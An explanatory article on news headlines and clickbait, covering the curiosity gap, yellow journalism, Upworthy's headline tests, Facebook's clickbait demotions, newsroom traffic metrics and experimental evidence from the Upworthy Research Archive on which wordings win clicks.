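# Personalization and accuracy in news headlines and recommendations: click pressure, clickbait and the evidence on trade-offs

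## Headlines, clicks and personalized feeds: the background

A headline is the short text above a news article. It also represents the article on home pages, in search results and in social media feeds. At a newspaper, a copy editor usually writes the headline, not the reporter. Online, recommender systems now choose which headlines each reader sees, publishers test several wordings and keep the one that draws the most clicks, and language models write some headlines. Much of this software learns from clicks, but the wording or story that attracts the most clicks may not be the one that best informs the reader.

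### What a headline does

The linguist Daniel Dor studied how copy editors at an Israeli national newspaper wrote headlines. He concluded that a headline is a selection device: it gives readers a summary, and only those particularly interested in the topic go on to the article. Ifantidou, who studied readers' reactions, saw headlines as texts in their own right, which people read for a rough update on the news. *You Won't Believe What's in this Paper!*, a linguistic study of clickbait, draws on both.

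A headline both summarizes and advertises its article, and these jobs conflict because a better summary gives readers less reason to click. This mattered less in print, where readers had already bought the whole paper. Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) point out in *The evolution of online news headlines* that online articles compete for attention individually, publishers can measure each article's success, and some publishers pay by the click.

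Many people read only the headline. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) covers more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links, from 2017 to 2020. Around 75% of the time, people shared a link without clicking on it. Penn State, whose researchers led the work, cautions that the data covered only widely shared links on Facebook. Some people may have read the story elsewhere before sharing it.

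Surveys give weaker evidence of the same pattern. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that, on average across 48 markets, 54% of people now get news from social media and video networks and 51% from publishers' own sites and apps. In the 27 markets with a question about clicking, only 17% of respondents said they always or often click through to news from social media, and 19% from search engines. Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the report, warned in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that people misremember such things. The percentages also seem to include people who get no news from social media, so the rate among those who do is probably higher.

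### Faithfulness and accuracy

Suppose the council of Harwick, an invented town, votes to shut the public swimming pool for eight months because engineers have found rust in the roof beams. The article reports the vote, the dates and the cost. It adds that the engineers saw no immediate danger, and mentions near the end that school swimming lessons will move to the next town. An editor could put any of these above it:

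- Faithful and dull: "Council approves pool maintenance programme"
- Faithful and appealing: "Harwick pool to shut for eight months after engineers find rust in roof"
- Withholding: "Engineers looked at the roof of Harwick pool. This is what they found"
- False: "Harwick pool to close for good after roof collapse"

A headline is faithful if it agrees with the article under it, which technical papers call factual consistency, and accurate if it agrees with the facts. Faithful headlines are usually accurate, but a headline can be one without the other when the article is wrong. Suppose a headline and its article both say the pool will be shut for eight months, but the reporter misread the council papers and the closure will last eighteen. The headline is faithful but inaccurate. If an editor who knew the true figure wrote "eighteen months" in the headline and left the article uncorrected, the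 headline would be accurate but unfaithful. Software that only compares a headline with its article can catch the unfaithful headline but not the inaccurate one.

The withholding headline is hard to place in this scheme because it says nothing false and does not contradict the article, yet it fails as a summary. Someone who scrolls past it learns nothing about the pool, whereas the false headline would leave that person believing that a roof fell in.

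### Clickbait and the curiosity gap

Clickbait, broadly defined, is a headline that tries to win clicks by exaggerating, misleading or withholding the point of the story. Withholding works through the curiosity gap, the difference between what a headline tells readers and what it makes them want to know. The idea goes back to Loewenstein's 1994 theory that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation people get when they notice a gap in their knowledge. In 2012, Peter Koechley, co-founder of the viral-content site Upworthy, turned it into a rule for headlines: "Too vague, and nobody cares. Too specific, and nobody needs to click."

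Koechley gave two headlines for the same story as an illustration. "Obama says gay marriage should be legal" was for Google, where people type in search terms, and "Now THIS is why I voted for Barack Obama" was for social media. *You Won't Believe What's in this Paper!* traces the difference to the word "this", which points to something and so raises the expectation that it is worth looking at. Readers have to click the link to find out what it is. From the headline alone, readers learn only that someone voted for Obama and had a reason.

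People who study or police clickbait disagree on whether a headline has to deceive anyone to count. When Facebook set out to reduce clickbait in 2014, El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, described it as a headline that urges people to click without telling them much about what they will see, a description that doesn't require deception. The same year, BuzzFeed's editor-in-chief, Ben Smith, said that clickbait meant tricking the reader or breaking a promise, and that BuzzFeed didn't publish any because its articles delivered what their headlines promised. Of the Harwick headlines, "This is what they found" is clickbait by Facebook's standard but acceptable by Smith's, provided the article answers the question. Smith's standard would rule out "Close for good after roof collapse", but Facebook's would not, because the headline leaves out nothing that a reader would need to click for.

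Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click*, favour the withholding definition and support it with examples from the Spanish-language press. One headline invites readers to find out the day's price of the unofficial dollar in Argentina. The article gives the price, so nobody is deceived, but the headline leaves out the one number that is the news. Another headline reports that a celebrity called her boyfriend a thief and a bad person. They don't count it as clickbait because, although it is sensational, it leaves no information gap. They also argue that labellers agree more when using their definition. Earlier projects that asked several people to label headlines as clickbait or not reached agreement scores between 0.36 and 0.73 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With the narrower definition and detailed instructions,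 three labellers reached 0.825 on 3,500 tweets. High agreement shows that people can apply the definition consistently, but it doesn't settle whether withholding is the right problem to worry about. A detector built on this definition would miss the false Harwick headline.

Platforms have since moved to broader rules. Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) counted exaggeration as clickbait, as well as withholding information. Meta's current guideline, *Clickbait Links*, defines clickbait mainly by the misleading expectations it creates, and treats withholding and sensational phrasing as ways of creating them. Google's binding rule is narrower than its advice. Its *Discover content policies*, which govern the personalized feed in its apps, bar previews that promise details missing from the content. Its February 2026 advice to publishers, as quoted in Momentic's *Google updates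 its Get on Discover recommendations*, also warns against withholding crucial information.

### Click-through rates and A/B tests

The click-through rate is the share of a headline's showings that end in a click. It is usually small. Nieman Lab, citing a study of Upworthy's archive, reports about 5.7 million clicks on more than 370 million showings, or roughly 1.5%.

To find out which of two wordings has the higher click rate, a publisher runs an A/B test. Software randomly assigns readers to see one version or the other, and the publisher compares their responses. Suppose 10,000 people see the dull Harwick headline and 150 click, while another 10,000 see the appealing one and 210 click. The rates are 1.5% and 2.1%. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should not differ systematically, so the gap comes from either the wording or luck. With groups this size, the standard error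 of the difference, which is the typical size of a purely random gap, is about 0.19 percentage points. The observed gap of 0.6 points is about three times that, so luck is an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 readers in each group, the same rates would mean 15 clicks against 21, a difference that luck could easily explain.

Upworthy worked this way on a large scale. According to Koechley, its staff wrote 25 headlines for every item, cut them to a few finalists and used experiments to pick the winner. The study that Nieman Lab quotes drew on 22,743 such trials, with about 105,000 versions in total. These tests are good evidence of which wording gets more clicks, but they don't measure whether a headline is faithful to the item, which has to be checked separately. The false Harwick headline might well have won if it had been among the finalists.

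### How a news recommender works

An A/B test typically finds one winning version for the whole audience. Personalization uses data about an individual reader to choose or word content for that reader. The main data are usually the headlines the reader has opened before, which the system treats as a record of their interests.

*Personalized News Recommendation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes the usual sequence. When a reader arrives, the system selects a small set of candidate articles from a large pool. It scores each one by how likely the reader is to click it, based on interests inferred from past clicks. It then ranks the candidates by score, shows the top few, records what the reader does and updates the reader's profile for the next visit. *Personalized News Recommendation with Multi-granularity Candidate-aware User Modeling* (2025) still ranks candidates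 by how well they match past clicks. To train its model, it pairs each story a reader clicked with stories the same reader saw at the same time but didn't click, and adjusts the model to score the clicked story higher.

Click prediction means estimating which item or wording a reader will click. Recommender papers often call success at this "accuracy", which here has nothing to do with truth. One common measure, AUC, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen clicked article a higher score than a randomly chosen unclicked one. If a reader clicks on "Harwick pool to close for good after roof collapse", a recommender that put it at the top of the list gets a perfect score, whether or not the headline is true.

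Clicks are also a poor record of interest. Wu and colleagues describe them as very noisy, and note that only a few systems also use other signals, such as reading time. *DebiasedRec* (2021) adds that a story's position on the page and its size affect how often people click on it, so a system can mistake the effect of prominence for interest. That model, like some others, assesses a story only by the text of its headline, so a misleading headline can distort its recommendations.

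Clicks are one form of engagement, which covers all recorded reactions to content, including reading time, likes, comments and shares. Engagement-based ranking orders a feed by the engagement each item is predicted to get. It overlaps with personalization, but either can occur without the other. A "most read" list ranks by engagement and is the same for everybody, while a feed built from topics a reader ticked on a form is personal and may ignore engagement.

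Economists distinguish stated preference, what people say they want, from revealed preference, what their behaviour suggests. The two conflict for clickbait. It gets plenty of clicks, but PBS reported that 80% of respondents to Facebook's own survey preferred posts that helped them decide whether to read the full article. Fortune (2016) asked which preference Facebook should follow. The survey figure may be too high, since few people would tell a pollster that they like clickbait. However, PBS also reported that readers left clickbait articles soon after opening them, so two measures of behaviour, clicks and reading time, conflicted for the same headline.

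### Where the pressure enters

Pressure to win clicks can affect how a headline is worded, which stories a reader sees, and what a publisher decides to produce. At Harwick, the editor determines the wording by choosing among the four headlines. A feed then affects selection when it ranks the pool story below a film star's divorce, even if both headlines are honest. Production changes when the newspaper looks at its traffic figures and sends nobody to the next council meeting.

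A headline style can spread without anyone intending it. Nickl and colleagues describe headline style as a case of cultural selection, in which a feature that has an advantage in production, diffusion or consumption should become more common, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Editors copy the headlines that did well, which are also the ones they saw most often.

These entry points raise three separate questions. The first is whether a headline is faithful to its article. The second is whether readers get lower-quality stories. The third is whether their news is more concentrated, meaning confined to fewer topics, sections or publishers. A feed of twenty football headlines is narrow even if every headline is faithful. For the second and third questions, it also matters whether a study measured exposure (what a reader is shown) or consumption (what the reader opens), because someone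 shown a varied feed may still open only the football stories.

### What personalization could do for accuracy

A single headline for everyone has to lead with a single fact, and for most people in Harwick the right one is the pool's closure. For a parent whose child has swimming lessons at school, the most useful fact is near the bottom of the article. A personalized headline could fit Dor's selection device to that parent by leading with this fact: "School swimming lessons to move while Harwick pool shuts for repairs". The article supports every word. The headline gives the parent an honest reason to click, which reduces the reason to exaggerate, and if they scroll on without clicking, what they remember is true and relevant to them.

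The same method can also produce a misleading headline. If a reader's click history is full of stories about accidents and official negligence, a system designed to maximize clicks would favor a headline like "Swimmers at risk under rusting roof at Harwick pool", even though the engineers saw no immediate danger. If both tailored headlines do well, the click data will look the same for each, and only a comparison with the article will show that one of them misrepresents it.

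## How clickbait became a concern in journalism

Complaints about headlines that oversell their stories are much older than the word "clickbait". Newspapers had a commercial reason to exaggerate once they began selling copies on the street. How headlines made money changed over the following century, as did how much editors could learn about their effect.

### The yellow press and the scare-head

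In New York in the 1890s, most men bought one newspaper a day from street vendors who shouted the headlines. Joseph Pulitzer had bought the *New York World* in 1883, filled it with crime stories, pictures and campaigns against corruption, and sold it for two cents a copy. William Randolph Hearst bought the rival *New York Journal* in 1895 and charged one cent. When the *Journal*'s circulation reached 150,000, Pulitzer cut his price to one cent. Higher circulation also brought in advertising, because department stores wanted the largest audience they could get. Critics called the style of both papers yellow journalism, after the Yellow Kid, a comic-strip character who appeared in each.

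The most sensational headlines were called scare-heads, a word the Oxford English Dictionary traces to 1887. That year Hearst's first paper, the *San Francisco Examiner*, reported a hotel fire in Monterey under a headline that began "Hungry, Frantic Flames" and ran to more than a hundred words. The headline was lurid and exaggerated, but someone who read nothing else would have learned which hotel had burned, that the guests had fled and that the building was in ashes. A headline in Pulitzer's *World*, "Was He a Suicide?", did withhold information.

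Most historians now reject the popular claim that the two papers' coverage of Cuba pushed the United States into war with Spain in 1898. President McKinley seldom if ever read the yellow papers, and newspapers elsewhere in the country rarely took their news from them. The historian Piero Gleijeses examined 41 major newspapers and found that only eight called for war, or for steps that would lead to it, before the battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour. Thirteen strongly opposed war until the fighting began. The best-known evidence for the popular claim is a telegram in which Hearst supposedly promised an artist in Cuba, "I'll furnish the war." The story comes from a memoir by the journalist James Creelman. Hearst denied it, and nobody has found the telegram. But Hearst also contributed to the legend. A week after war was declared, his paper asked readers on its front page how they liked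 "the Journal's war".

The complaint about headlines is better supported than the complaint about the war. The press historian Frank Luther Mott listed misleading headlines and huge scare headlines over minor news among the features of the yellow press. Both papers also did serious reporting, which their older competitors tended to ignore when attacking them.

The New York tabloids of the 1920s used the whole front page to advertise the paper. The *Daily News* began in 1919, and Hearst's *Daily Mirror* and the *Evening Graphic* followed in 1924. The *Graphic* became notorious for composite photographs of scenes that had never been photographed. In January 1928 the *Daily News* printed a secretly taken picture of Ruth Snyder, a convicted murderer, dying in the electric chair, under the headline "DEAD!" The headline was accurate, and the objection to it was one of taste.

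Journalists meanwhile tried to keep the business of selling papers out of the newsroom. According to Christin and Petre's *Making Peace with Metrics* (2020), Pulitzer himself insisted in 1904 that editors and reporters belonged to a profession and the men in the counting-room to a business. At the *Chicago Tribune* the two groups used separate lifts. Print journalists took little interest in audience surveys or readers' letters, and when they pictured a reader they often thought of a member of their own family. This was possible partly because sales figures covered the whole paper. An editor might see that a sensational headline had sold extra copies, but could not count how many buyers read the story.

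### Upworthy makes the curiosity gap a routine

Search engines and social feeds sent readers to single articles, so each headline had to attract people who might never see the rest of the publication. Software could count every visit, and, as Stanford News (2018) explains, more visitors and page views meant more advertising money for most American news sites.

Upworthy, the site that became most closely identified with clickbait, was launched in 2012 to get important subjects the attention that cat videos got. Its founders were Eli Pariser, who had run the activist organization MoveOn, and Peter Koechley, a former managing editor of the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Koechley told the Columbia Journalism Review that they worried the stories people were most likely to read were not the most important ones. In its early days, Upworthy mostly put emotional headlines on existing YouTube videos,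 according to Gizmodo.

Upworthy published only a couple of hundred items a month and put great effort into each one, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Viral math* (2014). Its editors wrote 25 headlines for each item and tested 4.3 of them on average. In the staff's instructions, quoted in Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023), the 24th headline will be terrible but the 25th will make its writer a legend. Upworthy thus withheld information from headlines systematically, with a quota and a test, where an earlier editor might have done so on a whim.

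Upworthy's headline style worked extremely well for about a year. At its peak in late 2013, the site reached 87 million visitors in a month, more than *The New York Times*. Other publishers copied the style, and a Twitter account called Saved You A Click mocked it. Pariser later conceded that some of the headlines were clickbait. In NPR's *Upworthy Was One Of The Hottest Sites Ever* (2017), he cited one that began "His first 4 sentences are interesting. The 5th blew my mind." He rated it two out of ten. The headline gave no hint that the video was about American health care.

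By its own figures, Upworthy's traffic then fell from 68 million visitors in December 2013 to 49 million in January 2014 and about 20 million by November 2014. Facebook announced its first change aimed specifically at clickbait in August 2014, after the steepest part of the fall, so the usual explanation that Facebook punished Upworthy for clickbait doesn't quite fit. But Facebook had already begun changing its feed in other ways around November 2013. Its engineers later said that people clicked on headlines like Upworthy's but didn't stay long on the sites, and that many heavily clicked stories got few shares.

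Upworthy's founders gave several other explanations for the drop in traffic. In Business Insider's *Facebook Changed How The News Feed Works*, Koechley said that November had been a freak month, so any normal month would look bad after it. When the decline continued into the spring, the company's leaders blamed themselves, according to the Benton Institute's *Upworthy's Traffic Is Still Headed Down. Blame Us, Not Facebook, Says Upworthy* (2014). By 2017 Pariser was saying that Facebook had wanted to promote its own content.

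Between November 2013 and January 2014, Upworthy lost 51% of its traffic, Elite Daily 47%, Vice 22% and the Huffington Post 16%, according to figures from the measurement firm comScore in Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal*. An unusual month at Upworthy wouldn't explain the other sites' losses. All of them relied on Facebook, so Facebook's changes are the most likely cause of that winter's drop. Reader fatigue probably also contributed to the longer decline. In Upworthy's own tests, emotionally charged words affected clicks less as time went on and other publishers adopted the same tricks.

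### How Facebook demoted clickbait

In August 2014, El-Arini and Tang of Facebook acknowledged that the feed showed clickbait posts to more people and placed them higher because they drew many clicks. To correct this, Facebook added two signals to the ranking. The first was whether people who clicked a link spent time away from Facebook or came straight back. The second compared the number of clicks with likes, comments and shares, on the theory that a story many people opened but few reacted to had disappointed its readers.

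Both signals measure what readers do after the click, so they depend on the article at least as much as on the headline. "Engineers looked at the roof of Harwick pool. This is what they found" could score well on both if the article was absorbing. A clear headline over a short, useful notice might score badly, because readers would get the reopening date in five seconds and leave without pressing anything.

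The August 2016 change was based on the wording of headlines instead. Facebook admitted that Pages, the accounts that publishers run on its site, were still relying on clickbait. Its staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information or exaggerated. Software then looked for phrases that were common in the clickbait headlines but absent from the others, much as a spam filter does. Facebook ranked links lower if they came from Pages or web domains that consistently posted such headlines, and lifted the penalty if they stopped. Ingram (2016) counted this as at least the fourth or fifth adjustment aimed at clickbait.

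Facebook's penalty for consistent offenders did not affect respectable publishers that used clickbait only occasionally. In *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines*, Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017) announced that the company would also demote individual posts. Facebook had by then categorized hundreds of thousands of headlines, and it split its filter in two because withholding information and exaggerating were easier to detect separately. Its example of withholding was "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS…", and its example of exaggeration was a headline that called ginger tea the secret of everlasting youth. Facebook tested the filter in more languages that year and added ten in 2018, including Romanian and Bengali.

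A phrase filter is good at catching clickbait style but much weaker at catching headlines that misrepresent their articles. The people who labelled the examples compared headlines with articles, but the software, as Facebook described it, learned only the phrases typical of clickbait. "Harwick pool to close for good after roof collapse" has no such phrases, so a filter of this kind would probably let it through even if it misrepresented the article.

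Reuters' *Facebook explains content it demotes in news feed in bid for transparency* (2021) reports that Facebook still demoted clickbait and exaggerated health claims when it published its guidelines that year. The company, now called Meta, removed fourteen guidelines in July 2025, including the one on sensationalist health content, according to its *Content Distribution Guidelines*.

Some publishers changed course. In 2014, Upworthy promoted a new measure, "attention minutes", in place of page views. Business Insider reported that Koechley apologized at a London conference in March 2015, saying "We sort of unleashed a monster". The site hired writers, moved towards original reporting and made videos in partnership with Facebook. Whenever a headline promised that a story would make people cry, Amy O'Leary, the new chief story officer, asked the writer whether they had actually cried. Upworthy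 eventually stopped testing headlines. It still rejects the clickbait label, and its reply to the 2023 study of its archive defined clickbait as a headline whose story fails to deliver. Ben Smith used the same definition at BuzzFeed, and it excludes most of Upworthy's old curiosity-gap headlines.

### Newsrooms with live figures

While Facebook was changing its feed, sociologists were studying how click figures affected newsrooms. In *The Traffic Factories*, Petre (2015) studied Gawker Media, a network of blogs, and *The New York Times*. Both used Chartbeat, a tool whose dashboard shows how many people are on each page of a site from second to second.

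One screen on the wall at Gawker ranked stories by their number of current readers, and another ranked writers by the visitors they had brought in over the past 30 days. Each site earned a bonus if it beat its monthly growth target. Managers also calculated what each writer cost in salary per 1,000 unique visitors and expected it to be no more than $20. A writer on a hypothetical salary of $5,000 a month would therefore have needed at least 250,000 unique visitors a month. Writers who exceeded the limit for long risked losing their jobs.

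Writers responded by repeating whatever had worked before and by posting very often, since hits were hard to predict. One compared frequent posting to buying more lottery tickets, and admitted it left less time for longer, reported pieces. Several described the dashboard as an addiction. Yet most didn't feel the traffic targets restricted what they could write. Some had left for more traditional employers and come back for the freedom.

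At the *Times* between 2011 and 2015, editors could see the figures but most reporters couldn't. Some staff feared that reporters would drift towards celebrity stories, but Petre thinks the bigger fear was that they would misread the data and use it to challenge editors' decisions. One editor was already tired of reporters who demanded a place on the home page because their story topped the most-emailed list. In 2016 the *Times* introduced its own dashboard for its journalists.

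Chartbeat's staff knew how touchy editors could be, and liked to retell a story about a competitor, Visual Revenue, whose software recommended where to place articles. When the cardinals elected a new pope in 2013, the software recommended that *The Sun*, a British tabloid, place the news far down its home page and lead with Katy Perry in a bikini. *The Sun*'s digital editor overruled it. Chartbeat chose not to offer recommendations, and gave prominence to measures such as reading time that were supposed to reward good journalism. At Gawker, many writers and editors largely ignored these measures and watched the dial that showed the number of current readers.

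Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, found that an American newsroom and a French one responded differently to traffic data. The American editors set traffic goals and relied heavily on the numbers, while their staff writers paid less attention to them. The French editors were wary of the numbers, according to The Society Pages, but their writers followed them closely, and some said the numbers affected their mood or their reporting decisions.

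Headline tests linked audience figures more closely to the wording of headlines. For *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*, Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019) interviewed ten people in 2018, mostly the audience and social media staff who ran such tests. A writer or editor typically supplied two to five headlines for a test on the home page. In some newsrooms an editor then decided whether to use the winning headline, while in two the system switched to it automatically.

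Eight of the ten disliked clickbait and saw it as a fad that audiences had punished. Only one pointed out that testing headlines for clicks rewards clickbait. Reporters had told this person that they deliberately wrote "very clickbaity headlines" to win the test and get a boost in the site's feed. The others trusted editors to keep the candidate headlines honest, and editors could veto any headline that was inaccurate or missed the point of the story.

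That veto may not catch a change of emphasis. The *New York Post* once tested "Is watching porn harmful to your health?" against "This is what porn does to your brain" for the same article. Only the second headline presupposes an effect, but the interviewees generally treated such variants as fair versions of a story and used clicks to choose between them. The study can't establish how often this leads to misleading headlines, because Hagar and Diakopoulos interviewed only ten volunteers, most of them responsible for the practice they were describing, and didn't compare the winning headlines with the articles.

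### "What is a story if it is never read?"

Editors defend the pursuit of clicks as a way to get feedback from the public that journalism exists to serve. The journalism scholar Nikki Usher asked in 2010, "What is a story if it is never read?", and Christin and Petre heard versions of this question throughout their fieldwork. One of Hagar and Diakopoulos's interviewees said that print newspapers could run dull headlines because they were profitable, and came to mistake dullness for ethics. Others defended popular stories as a subsidy for other reporting. Jill Abramson, who edited the *Times* from 2011 to 2014, used to joke that the lighter, advertising-friendly material paid for the Baghdad bureau.

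This is a good argument for choosing "Harwick pool to shut for eight months after engineers find rust in roof" over "Council approves pool maintenance programme". It is a much weaker defence of headlines that withhold information or exaggerate, because it leaves out the people who don't click. The median headline in Upworthy's tests drew clicks from about 1% of the people who saw it, so nearly all of them read only the headline, at least on that occasion.

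Press codes give those people some protection. The Editors' Code of Practice, which the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) enforces for many British newspapers and magazines, requires the press to take care not to publish "inaccurate, misleading or distorted information or images, including headlines not supported by the text". In the United States, the Society of Professional Journalists asks journalists, in a voluntary code, "not to misrepresent or oversimplify in promoting, previewing or summarizing a story". The British rule is about whether a headline is faithful to the article, so it covers the false Harwick headline but barely applies to "This is what they found", which the article does support.

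IPSO applied the rule to *The Sun* in 2016, after the paper ran the front-page headline "Queen backs Brexit" during the referendum campaign on leaving the European Union. The article reported critical remarks about the EU that the Queen had allegedly made years earlier. Buckingham Palace complained, and IPSO ruled that the headline was significantly misleading because the article did not show that she had taken a side in the referendum. *The Sun* had to print the ruling and refer to it on the front page.

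Everyone who bought that edition saw the same three words, so it was clear what the paper had published. A headline test shows different wordings to different readers at the same time and drops the less successful ones, perhaps within the hour. Hearst could compare one day's sales with the next, but he never knew how the same edition would have sold under another headline. Testing software lets an editor make that comparison, at least for clicks. The reader who might have complained about a misleading version may never see it, and the thousands who did see it have no reason to suspect that there was another.

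## Which headlines win clicks in experiments

Much of the experimental evidence on headline wording comes from an archive of tests run by the publisher Upworthy. Outsiders rarely see the headlines that lose a publisher's tests, and Upworthy's are the main exception. Good Worldwide, which merged with Upworthy in 2017, gave the test records to researchers, and Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) made them public in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. The archive holds 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, with 150,817 versions, about 538 million showings and 8.2 million clicks.

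### How Upworthy's tests worked

Article pages on Upworthy showed previews of other articles, and one of these previews could be under test. Software picked a version of it at random for each browser session and recorded whether the reader clicked. Each version had a headline, usually an image, and sometimes a line or two of text. The archive doesn't include the images but numbers each one, so researchers can test the effect of wording by comparing headlines that advertised the same article in the same place with the same picture.

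The preview sometimes sat at the bottom of the page, and the software counted it as shown even if the reader never scrolled that far. The mix of readers also changed from day to day. Many arrived through social media, and Upworthy's staff believed that when a story about a celebrity spread widely, that celebrity's fans could make up most of the audience for whatever test was running. Random assignment kept the comparison fair, but the winner was the version those particular readers preferred.

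Editors watched the totals come in and stopped a test when they felt they had seen enough. Nobody calculated beforehand how many readers a test would need. The dashboard's "significance" figure compared a version with earlier tests on the same pages, using a formula that engineers kept changing, and didn't measure statistical significance. Editors sometimes published a version that had lost.

The archive also had a fault. In some tests, one version was shown more often than another by a margin that random assignment would rarely produce. J. Nathan Matias, who co-leads the archive, thinks the likely cause was a cache, which stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have stored a page with one version of the headline, served that copy to everyone until it expired, and then done the same with the next version. Readers therefore saw different headlines at different times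 of day, so a difference in clicks could be due to the time rather than the wording.

The problem affected 22% of the tests, all between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, a period that includes Upworthy's peak. After finding it, Matias and his colleagues contacted seven teams that had used the Upworthy Research Archive to study cause and effect. The teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially. The archive's team now discourages researchers from using tests from those months to confirm hypotheses.

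### How much of a win is luck

A fair test can still pick the wrong winner if too few people take part. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, calculated that the average version in the archive had 3,569 showings and that the average click-through rate was 1.52%, or about 54 clicks. Suppose two equally appealing versions each get that many showings. The standard error of the difference between their rates is

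√(2 × 0.0152 × 0.9848 ÷ 3,569) ≈ 0.0029, or 0.29 percentage points.

By the usual 95% standard, a gap in click rates counts as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, a threshold of 0.57 percentage points here, or 37% of the average rate. If one version gets 54 clicks, the other needs about 75 to meet that standard.

Even a version that really was 37% better would pass only about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. It would have to be about 53% better to pass four times in five.

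The more versions a test compares, the more likely it is that some will differ noticeably by chance. Upworthy's tests had between four and five versions on average. If readers liked five versions equally, the highest click rate would still average 1.76% and the lowest 1.28%, which makes the apparent winner more than a third better than the apparent loser. In about 29% of such tests, at least one pair would differ enough to pass the 95% standard. Stopping a test when the figures look good makes false winners even more common.

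One test from the archive compared three headlines for a story about gas drilling in New York. "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 showings. "How YOU Can Help New York Stay Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes" got 19 from 2,639. The winner, with 34 clicks from 2,734 showings, called Yoko Ono "The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking". Its lead over the first headline is statistically significant at the 95% level, but its lead over the second falls just short. Other tests were much more decisive. In one, two headlines for a story about attitudes to gay people got 120 and 41 clicks, from about 4,100 showings each.

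Newer testing software can still pick winners by chance. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, studied tests at *The Washington Post*, where the software declares a winner once a test reaches 95% confidence. If that hasn't happened after 20 minutes, the test ends and the version with the highest click rate wins. This is a sensible way to choose a headline, since the newspaper has to run one and the leading version is the most likely to be best, but it is a poor way to learn what works. If "This is what they found" wins by ten clicks by chance, an editor who sees the result may use the phrase for years.

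### Which wording gets more clicks

Pooling thousands of tests reduces the influence of chance on the results. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, counted positive and negative words in 53,699 headlines from 12,448 Upworthy tests. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. They had registered their predictions before seeing most of the data, so they are unlikely to have picked out a pattern after the fact.

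These percentages are relative. A 2.3% increase would raise the average click rate in their data from 1.39% to 1.42%, or roughly one extra click in a typical Upworthy test. An editor would need about a million showings of each version to detect an effect that small in a single test. But the extra clicks would add up for a site with hundreds of millions of showings.

The effect depended on the kind of negativity. Sad words increased clicks, while fearful words reduced them, contrary to the team's prediction, and the result for angry words was inconclusive. Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger and fear may matter more for sharing, which is public, than for clicking, which is private. Negative words increased clicks most for stories about government and the economy.

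Word counts are a crude measure of tone. The dictionary scored "kind" as positive even in a headline that called a question "kind of important". Readers were randomly assigned to headlines, but editors chose the words, so a headline with "awful" in it probably differed from its rivals in other ways too. The 2.3% therefore includes the effect of whatever else Upworthy's editors usually put in headlines with negative words.

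Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, compared 24,333 pairs of headlines for the same article. If only one headline in a pair contained a negative word, the odds that it performed better rose by about 20%, other features being equal. The increase was 27% for "I", "me" or "my", and 24% for "he", "she" or "it". "We" and "our" lowered the odds by about 14%. Addressing the reader as "you", a standard clickbait device, had no clear effect, and neither did positive words. Using all these features together, the team predicted the winner only 54.42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

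Numbers in headlines seem to increase clicks. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, cite a finding by Peters and colleagues (2026) that numerals in Upworthy headlines raised click-through by 5.2% after controls. In the headline pairs that Jung and An examined, headlines with a question mark lost more often than rivals without one (the correlation between having a question mark and winning was −0.174). These pairs all had a clear winner, so the link may be weaker among headlines in general.

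Earlier experiments on questions and other curiosity-gap headlines gave contradictory results. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, list nine results, of which three were negative, two positive and four unclear. They suspected that the experiments disagreed because each had classed headlines as either curiosity or summary, when the effect depends on how much a headline reveals.

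To measure concreteness, the researchers used a dictionary of words that people had rated for it. "Tomato" scores 5, "sound" 3.7 and "idea" 1.62. They gave the names of people, places and organizations a 5, and averaged the scores across each headline. The averages agreed fairly well with the judgments of 176 volunteers (a correlation of 0.61). They then compared headlines within 8,977 tests.

More concrete wording helped when the headlines in a test were vague and hurt when they were already concrete. In the vaguest tests, the study's model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a fairly concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one. In the most concrete tests, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the less concrete one. Koechley's rule that a headline can be too vague or too specific was therefore right, at least for his own readers. Being too specific was the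 more common mistake, since 50.9% of tests were in the range where more concrete wording clearly hurt and only 8.7% were in the range where it clearly helped.

Concreteness is only a rough guide to how much a headline withholds. "Engineers looked at the roof of Harwick pool. This is what they found" mentions engineers, a roof and a pool, so it could score quite well even though it leaves out what the reader wants to know. Still, of the features in this research, concreteness involves the most direct trade-off between clicks and information. In half of Upworthy's tests, less specific headlines got more clicks. By contrast, an editor can use a numeral, drop a question mark or choose a gloomier word without making a headline less faithful.

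### Do the results hold elsewhere?

Upworthy was an American site famous for curiosity-gap headlines, so its readers may have liked such headlines more than other people do. Those readers were also getting used to the headlines. Robertson and colleagues found that click-through rates fell steeply as the site aged, and suggest that its style worked best while it was new. A finding from 2014 may no longer apply to readers who have seen another decade of clickbait.

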